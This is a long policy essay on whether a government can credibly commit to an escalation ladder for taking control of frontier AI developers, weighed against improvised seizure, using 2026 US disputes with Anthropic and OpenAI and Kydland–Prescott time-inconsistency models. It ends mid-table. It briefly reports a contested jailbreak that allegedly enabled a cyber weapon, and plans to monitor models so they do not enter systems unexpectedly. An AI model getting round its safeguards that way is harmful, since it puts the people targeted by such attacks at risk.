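# Agreed Escalation or Improvised Seizure: Can a Government Bind Itself on Taking Control of AI Developers?

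## What is being compared, and credible to whom?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Private shareholders own them, and for some years the US government treated them much like any other software business. That has become harder because a model that can repair a bank's software can also search for flaws in a foreign state's networks, and officials worry that it could help somebody make a biological weapon. These risks have led people to ask when and how a government would take control of these companies, which few asked before 2024.

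State control means any government power to direct a developer's models, computing power, staff or management, with or without ownership. A government can acquire it in two ways. The first is an escalation ladder, a series of steps fixed in law beforehand. Each step, or rung, has a procedure and a trigger, which is the condition that permits or requires the state to take that step. The second is ad hoc seizure, in which the government waits for a crisis and then uses whatever general powers it has, with no previously agreed trigger or procedure for AI. Ad hoc seizure includes measures short of confiscation, such as an order to withdraw a single model under a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose.

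How agreed escalation compares with improvised seizure depends on credibility, meaning how strongly others expect a government to do what it said it would when the time comes.

### A sample ladder

No American statute contains a full ladder for AI. The one below is an illustration, running from light to heavy, and its triggers are only examples. ("Weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training; whoever copies them has the model.)

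| Rung | What the state may do | A possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | Require notice of large training runs, test results and incidents | A training run passes a set amount of computing power |
| 2. Mandatory testing | Examine a model before release | The developer's own tests show skill at finding unknown software flaws |
| 3. Approval before release | Refuse or delay a release | Government tests show real help towards a biological weapon |
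| 4. Halt orders | Stop a training run, or withdraw a model already on sale | A serious incident, or a jump in capability that the developer concealed |
| 5. Officials inside the company | Station inspectors with access to staff, systems and records | The developer disobeys an earlier order |
| 6. Custody of weights and computing power | Hold the model files and data centres, and decide who uses them | A foreign state steals a model, or nearly does |
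| 7. Control of management | Appoint and dismiss directors and executives | The developer cannot or will not secure its models |
| 8. Ownership | Acquire some or all of the shares | Congress finds that no lighter rung is enough |

The order is debatable. Nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants that never receive a halt order, so placing officials inside the company might belong lower in the sequence. The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, uses three broader stages. The state first gains visibility into the companies, then a say over training runs and releases, and then integrates the companies into its defence and intelligence operations. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if the government finds those stages inadequate, or after a crisis.

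The same analysis names four developments that could push Washington upwards: a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in a field such as cyber operations or biology, a training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. A legislator could, with some effort, turn the capability threshold into a trigger. Military dependence would be much harder to turn into one, because it builds up contract by contract and can't be tied to a specific date.

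### Control without ownership

A government can have most forms of control over a company without owning it, so "nationalization", the usual word for all of this, is misleading. U.S. Steel is an example. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel took it over, the US government obtained a "golden share", a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the Trump administration has used this share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

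A government can also hold shares mainly as an investment. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump said the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel had made the country about $60 billion.

The equity proposals of 2026 combine money and control over the companies in different proportions. On June 18, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Trump had already said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he called making the public "a partnership in this revolution", according to Lichtenberg (2026)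 in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

A promise not to nationalize therefore rules out little. Trump made one in late September, when *TIME* magazine asked whether he would nationalize the frontier companies and he said no. He could keep that promise and still take the first seven steps on the sample ladder.

### What an improvising government could reach for

A government without a ladder still has powers. The main ones in the United States are these:

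- **Defense Production Act (1950):** the President can make companies accept federal contracts and serve them ahead of other customers.
- **Export control law:** the government can demand a licence before "dual-use" technology, which has civilian and military uses, goes to foreigners; Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, reads the Export Control Reform Act as reaching commercial AI.
- **Emergency economic powers:** under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest.
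- **Procurement exclusions:** the government can stop buying from a developer, and in some cases can bar its contractors from using the developer's products.

Lawyers disagree about how far these extend. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked which existing laws could support the tracking and licensing of frontier models. They counted the Defense Production Act, the export rules and the emergency economic powers among the most promising, but thought a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, addressed the narrower question of whether the President could compel developers to submit models for vetting. It treated the Defense Production Act as a possible basis but dismissed the emergency economic powers fairly quickly.

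Even the Defense Production Act is weaker than its reputation suggests. The original statute let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. To use the compulsory powers that remain, the President must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the national defence cannot otherwise get enough of it without serious disruption to the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Computing power might fit that description, but a model fits it badly because anyone holding the weights can copy it cheaply. Still, the President makes the finding, so the barrier is lower than it looks.

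The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, and the Act lapsed as recently as the autumn of 2025. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would confine the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters, which would give even this general statute something like a trigger. For now, the government regularly uses the Act for purposes far from AI. In October 2026 the administration turned to it to raise fuel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

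An improvising government also does not always need a statute. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations. A company that depends on the federal government for chips, power and permits may well treat such a request as an order.

### Three promises, several audiences

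A government that enacts a ladder makes three promises at once, and they come apart easily.

The government makes three promises. The first is that it will move to the corresponding rung when events meet a trigger, and failing to do so is forbearance. The second is that it will not move before the trigger or go beyond the rung that the trigger allows, and doing either is overreach. The third is that the official named in the law will decide, on the evidence the law requires and with whatever hearing or appeal it grants. Breaches of procedure seldom occur alone. An official who skips the hearing is usually in a hurry to take more than the law allows, and one who orders yet another review is often looking for a reason to do nothing. Overreach and forbearance therefore remain the two ways to break the agreement, and either is likely to appear first as a breach of procedure.

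Developers care most about the government's restraint, as the reporting rung shows. A company that tells the government its new model can find unknown flaws in software gives it evidence for moving to a heavier rung. The company risks little by being candid if it trusts the government to stop where the law stops, but otherwise it has a reason to test less or write less down. Developers also have an interest in the promise to act, because a company will accept an expensive halt more readily if it expects its competitors to face the same one.

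AI developers' staff have influence of their own because they can leave. A researcher might accept inspectors in the building but refuse to work on weapons. The Cairo Review lists a staff revolt against defence work among the events that would lead policymakers to seek compulsory powers, so employees who doubt the government's restraint could help bring about what they fear.

The promise to act matters most to the public, since ordinary people cannot inspect a model and rely on the state to do it. They also have some stake in restraint. Thierer points out that officials with power over AI companies could use it to shape the answers citizens get from the models, citing the long record of American regulators pressuring broadcasters.

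Rival states are the hardest audience to convince. Beijing would have to believe that Washington will stop a dangerous American project and that government custody of the weights is not the start of a weapons programme. From outside, a safety intervention and a weapons programme can look identical. The Cairo Review argues that if the United States treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will read every tie between a company and the government as containment. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the danger of war as high if the US government races to build advanced AI itself, and as middling if it leaves development to private companies. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but their direction is plausible, since the heavy rungs of escalation that would reassure Americans are the ones most likely to alarm China.

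The commitment must also be credible to later officials, who will have to carry it out. An official who takes office in 2029 has to believe that the law still binds, that colleagues will follow the same procedure, and that acting on a trigger will not end their career. Even if the earlier government was sincere, its successors may have good reasons to depart from the plan. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce today is no longer the one the government prefers when it must act.

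Because a ladder has so many audiences, one of its promises can be credible while another is not. Suppose Congress had enacted the sample ladder before Trump spoke to *TIME*. Stan reports that in the interview Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation, saying it could put companies out of business, and also said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer listening to him would have doubted both that the government would act on the approval rung and that it would show restraint on the ownership rung. After a catastrophic cyberattack, hardly anyone would doubt the government's willingness to act, but people would worry about whether it would stop.

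A government's restraint is probably most credible when it concerns a full takeover, because buying or seizing a whole company raises questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that no government could settle quickly, whatever its intentions.

### From forecast to live dispute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea that the US government would take charge of AI development to a wide audience in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work. The leading companies would merge, more or less "voluntarily", the core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would fund the project. He wrote that this did not have to be literal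 nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

He expected the government to improvise, as it did in March 2020, when the country had ignored Covid and then, within a few weeks, shut down while Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He thought the response to AI would be just as late and blunt. He also doubted that rules would work, because officials at the decisive moment would face new and ambiguous evidence every week and have to make decisions that nobody could define ahead of time. If he is right about that, it is a reason to doubt any ladder, however well Congress drafts the triggers.

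The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation as a sign of growing pressure for government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario of direct government control and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous.

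Later in 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke answered Aschenbrenner with the idea of "soft nationalization". They described thirteen groups of policy levers, from reporting rules and resident liaisons to golden shares and full acquisition, and expected Washington to use them one after another as its security concerns grew. They saw total nationalization as a last resort, because the companies were too large, the legal fights too long and American officials too attached to private competition. These obstacles are real, but they matter less the more frightened a government is. A company's size would not much deter a government that believed the company was about to lose control of a superhuman system.

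Their picture of gradual control is easy to confuse with a ladder, but a ladder's steps and triggers are set in law before anyone needs them. A government that picks whichever measure suits the latest scare may tighten control gradually for years and still improvise each time.

By 2026 the dispute had moved from whether the state would intervene to whether it should. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants full public ownership, arguing that oligarchs cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization and the "soft" kind that works through equity stakes. Thierer expects either to replace competition with political favour, and cites Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, who has warned against a fusion of corporate and government power. Thierer would accept broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, and so might accept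 the lowest rungs of the ladder, but would presumably see a statute that spelled out the upper rungs as an invitation to use them. Barnett and Scher oppose a government-run project because they think it would race towards systems that nobody knows how to control. Yet they want the legal and technical means to halt AI development in place before there is the political will to use them, which is close to the case for a ladder.

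Of the 2024 forecasts, Cheng and Katzke's gradual picture has held up better so far than Aschenbrenner's. As of December 2026 there is no government AGI project and the companies have not merged, though Aschenbrenner's dates have yet to arrive. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day route for developers to give the government access to new models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, already calls the arrangement de facto licensing. The gradual picture fits the order of events less well. Also in June, the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. That is a halt order on the sample ladder, two rungs above testing, which was still voluntary at the time.

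## What happened when the US government acted without an agreed ladder in 2026?

The export controls of June 2026 followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration. The conflict began with a military contract, and the administration initially complained that Anthropic restricted its model too much.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department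 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The chronology comes from a later appeals court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes.

Anthropic wanted a guarantee about two uses, while the Pentagon wanted no supplier to have a say over lawful military operations and came to fear that Anthropic might exercise one. Under Secretary Emil Michael explained this fear in a memorandum, citing Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with the contractor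 Palantir about the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael thought it raised real doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

The government went well beyond ending a contract. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures. In procurement law, a supply chain risk is, roughly, the danger that someone will sabotage or subvert a government system through a product the government buys. On March 6, the department's chief information officer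 ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth's measures excluded a supplier. He did not use the Defense Production Act, which instead compels a company to serve the government. Exclusion could not give the military a version of Claude without the two prohibitions, but it attached a heavy penalty to refusal, which other developers could see.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. The federal district court in Northern California heard the challenge to the designation made under a defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. It blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The court called the government's evidence "slim" and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech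 and denied it the process the Constitution requires before such a penalty. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report that Anthropic won a permanent injunction.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, instead upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one on September 25. Congress gave that court sole charge of challenges under the Act. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so the majority thought the risk existed even if the company's intentions were good. The department had skipped advance notice, citing urgency, but the majority thought any error was harmless because Anthropic had argued its case afterwards and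 lost. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deceptive subversion, which does not include an openly stated contract term. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her objection is strong because, on the majority's reading, almost any developer that retrains its models and enforces its terms of use could qualify as a supply chain risk, and the Secretary would choose which to exclude.

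On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law stands.

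### Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities, and the administration began work on a policy for such models. Trump postponed one version of an executive order in May. He signed another on June 2 that cut the proposed government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

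Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up the review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to help decide how much cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The capability threshold is something like a trigger, but a model that crosses it gives the government no new power over the developer. The law firm Linklaters also warns in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* that developers may not know where the threshold is until the NSA has made a determination.

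The section's final clause, which reassured the industry, bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. Linklaters treats this as a legally effective ban on mandatory preclearance, though one that a president could easily revise or repeal. As late as June 12, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the administration as relying on voluntary cooperation from developers.

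### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m., three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

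Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce normally controls a technology through a public rule that companies can comment on before it takes effect. With an "is informed" letter, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, so the company must stop those exports until it has a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly regular in the chip trade, where Commerce has used them to restrict sales to particular Chinese buyers and has often followed them with public restrictions. Commerce had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, and no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

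Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. But it had cut off all foreigners and had not explained what military-intelligence use the models made possible. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

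More fundamentally, it is unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet has received an export at all. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country only if somebody "releases" the technology. A user of Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Its definition of a deemed export even leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

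Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But distillation resembles the slow reconstruction of source code from object code, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay says there is no clear reason why the regulations should cover distillation but not reconstruction.

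Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the authority plausible at first sight. He suggested that Commerce might treat dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, as controlled technology. The letter undercut that idea, because in it Commerce restricted the models themselves and named no category of output. Rozenshtein also noted that in January the House had passed a Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use of American technology under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Commerce probably had solid authority over access by foreign employees who handle the weights directly, but its authority over access by ordinary users looks doubtful.

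On June 23, Legion Legaltech, a company that used the models, sued the government in Washington. It argued that access to a model does not count as release, and that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", a category Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused.

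Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It conceded that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, but argued that if that was grounds for a recall, almost no frontier developer could release anything new.

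In a third account, from a single source, officials worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that confusion about the facts hid confusion about the test for restricting a model. A government can restrict a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do, or because it has a sensitive capability, even if other models on the market have it too. Anthropic's defence, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, works only under the first test. Commerce had not said which test it was using. A federal centre was already testing frontier models before release, under agreements with the companies, but no published standard linked its findings to any restriction.

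The government lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after the letter, once the two sides negotiated a fix. Lifting them removed much of the pressure for a court to decide whether remote access is an export.

### Did the letter break the order?

The administration's actions did not contradict the text of the June 2 order, although the Center for American Progress calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. The no-licensing clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it applies only to the section on voluntary testing, and Commerce did not act under that section. It claimed a power under export law, and section 5 of the order provides that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law" to a department. Section 5 can only preserve authority that exists, so if Commerce overstepped, it overstepped the export statutes. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the no-licensing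 clause either, because the order gives private parties no enforceable rights.

The letter did contradict what the order had led developers to expect. Trump had opened the order by refusing to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, and had promised to work with the private sector "collaboratively". Ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed a literal licence requirement, and a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable. Developers who had planned around the order had some reason to feel misled, even if officials really had asked for a fix first.

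So the June order's promise was narrower than many readers thought. A legislator who wanted a ladder to restrain the government would have to state whether the government could still use export controls and other general powers against a developer that has met none of the ladder's triggers.

### A framework that nobody outside could read

At the administration's request, OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad release on July 8. No statute or order required OpenAI to wait those twelve days.

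On August 4 officials presented the voluntary framework that the June order had called for to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together the main points from people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by a mixed group of officials. During the review the model is kept in a high-security environment, and even the developer's own employees may have limited access. Companies that publish their weights seem to fall outside the framework and so avoid its burdens, but some fear that customers will come to prefer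 models with the government's approval.

The Center for American Progress argues that the June letter, the GPT-5.6 request and the secret framework together amount to licensing. Thierer, from the opposite side of politics, also describes a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration produced. The description fits GPT-5.6 fairly well, because OpenAI asked to release a model, waited and got permission. It fits the framework less well, because a licensing system penalizes companies that go ahead without permission, and no developer is known to have suffered for declining a review. The Center responds that nobody needed to spell out the penalty because developers had all seen what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference about motives, though OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with a large customer.

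The no-licensing clause matters more here than it did for the June letter, because officials wrote the framework under section 3, the section the clause limits. If they made reviews compulsory based on the framework alone, they would be breaking the order's terms.

The Center also points out that secrecy would let an administration name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one without anyone knowing. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Several bills now before Congress would replace the current practice with a statutory process.

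### The "morally binding" accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed an accord that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Amodei, standing with the other signatories, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

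Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the country's AI efforts, according to Clark's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). On December 3 its members met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models "around critical areas", so that the models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The signatories have not yet fully defined the critical areas, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*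 (2026).

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since each company is due to have an auditor by New Year's Day, but they give the government no new power. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the accord falls short even of the reporting rung on the sample ladder. It also does not say what happens if an audit finds problems.

### What improvisation bought, and its price

Set against the sample ladder, the year's measures look like this:

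| Measure | Nearest rung | Legal basis | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designations of Anthropic, March | None | Two procurement statutes | A court set one aside; the other is in force |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | 4. Halt orders | Export control law, in dispute | Lifted after 18 days |
| Request to OpenAI, June | 3. Approval before release | None; OpenAI agreed | Broad release approved on July 8 |
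| Testing framework, August | 2. Testing, but voluntary | Executive Order 14409 | Unpublished |
| Accord, September 29 | None | None | First deadline December 31 |

After June 12 the government moved from heavier measures to lighter ones, the reverse of what a ladder prescribes.

Acting without an agreed ladder did let the government move quickly. Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after its launch, while officials needed two months to write even a voluntary framework. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, that speed mattered, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The government could also reverse itself quickly, without a vote or a new rule, and private talks could address the particular flaw, which a statute drafted years earlier probably could not. These advantages depended on both sides wanting a settlement. Rozenshtein noted that the government feared a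 long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. Hegseth had no such reason to relent over Claude. On June 3 he refused to reconsider the supply chain designation, and it still applies six months later.

Some of the harm fell on companies that had nothing to do with the dispute. A developer reading about Fable could not tell what to avoid, because the government had never stated its test. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be right, but outsiders have no way to compare it with the judgement in June that a contested jailbreak justified a worldwide recall.

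Legal uncertainty is a problem for the government too. If a court holds that remote access is not an export, officials will lose their quickest tool, perhaps during a worse emergency.

The suspicion of favouritism may last longest. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Hegseth treated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials may have had good evidence about Fable and none about its rivals, but because the letter was secret, they could not show that they weren't acting on a grudge. Just Security's contributors pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

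The June letter may also make companies less willing to report weaknesses to the government. According to the government, the letter followed a report from a business partner, possibly Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic. The next company in that position may tell only the developer.

A statute with stated triggers would have addressed many of the complaints about what happened in June. Anthropic asked for one in its statement on the day it switched the models off, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Such a statute would have helped much less in the Pentagon dispute, because Hegseth objected to limits on how the military could use Claude, and a test of dangerous capability would have been irrelevant to that objection. A ladder could have protected Anthropic in that dispute only if Congress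 had also narrowed the procurement powers he used.

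## Why would a government break a promise it made sincerely?

A statute with stated triggers would have helped developers in June only if officials had kept to it. Officials might break such a commitment in bad faith, but sincere officials might break it too. They may mean what they announce, want only what is good for the public and understand the situation perfectly, and still find when the time comes that another course is better than the one they promised. Anyone who can foresee this will not rely on the announcement.

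### Houses on a flood plain

For a long time economists saw no general reason to bind a competent government. A government with discretion could adopt any good policy that a rule would prescribe, and it remained free to do something else. Stanley Fischer's survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* describes this "apparent dominance of discretion" as the weak point in the case for rules until 1977.

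In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the macroeconomists Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Once people build there, though, the government's best option is to pay for dams and levees. Buyers know this, so unless a law forbids building, the houses go up and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams. The government could sincerely announce that it will never protect the plain, but that would keep nobody away, because everyone can see what it will want to do once families live there.

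Their other example was patents. After an inventor has spent the money and made the invention, society gains most by letting everybody use it freely. A government that reasoned this way about each invention as it appeared would soon have few inventions to share. Hardly anyone proposes such a policy. Governments instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the cost of a temporary monopoly, and they settle the answer before the inventor starts work. (Kydland and Prescott also suspected that oil companies were holding back investment for fear of a later tax on their profits.)

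Both cases have the same structure. People act first, guessing what the government will do later, and then the government acts. A government that fixes its policy in advance takes two effects into account: what the policy does when it arrives, and how people behave beforehand because they expect it. A government that decides on the day considers only the first, since people have already acted. If S is social welfare, p₂ the later policy, and x₁ and x₂ what people do before and after, the effect that the second government leaves out is

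∂x₁/∂p₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor measures how strongly early behaviour responds to the expected policy, and the bracket measures how much that behaviour matters to society. Discretion does as well as a binding rule only if one of them is zero. Neither is likely to be zero for AI developers, because what a company tests, reports and builds depends on how it expects the state to treat it, and public safety depends on those choices.

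Even a well-meaning government can face this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains their Nobel prize, stresses that the problem can arise even when government and citizens share the same aims and no unforeseen shock occurs. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it can arise even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott themselves wrote that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil". Electing wiser or kinder people would therefore not solve the problem.

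### Inflation that buys nothing

Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced it to a few lines of algebra. The public forms an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and builds it into wages and loans. The government chooses actual inflation, π, so as to make this cost as small as possible:

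½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit from unexpected inflation. If prices rise more than workers and lenders expected, real wages fall, firms hire more, and the government's debts shrink in real terms. Both a and b are positive.

When the government chooses, it can no longer change πᵉ. A little more inflation adds aπ to the harm and b to the benefit, so it raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. But the public can do the same sum. People expect b/a, the surprise is zero, and the benefit disappears. What remains is a cost of b²/2a, which the government would have avoided entirely had it been able to bind itself to zero inflation. With a = 1 and b = 4, and inflation in per cent, the possibilities are these:

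| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 4 | −8 (a gain) |
| A binding rule holds inflation at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The government has discretion, and people know it | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The top row is the best outcome, but it can't last, because people will stop believing a promise that the government gains by breaking. Since the government is free to try for the top row, everybody ends up in the bottom row. An honest official can't escape this by keeping inflation at zero. If people still expect 4 per cent, firms have agreed to wages that they can't afford at stable prices, and the loss is 16, twice the loss from allowing the inflation people expect.

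### A game about reporting

The same logic applies to both ways of breaking an escalation ladder. The two games below are illustrations with made-up numbers.

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model has a dangerous capability, which the developer can report or conceal. The state has promised a limited response to any report, such as a delay while the company repairs its safeguards, but once it has the report, it could take over the company instead.

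| What happens | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|
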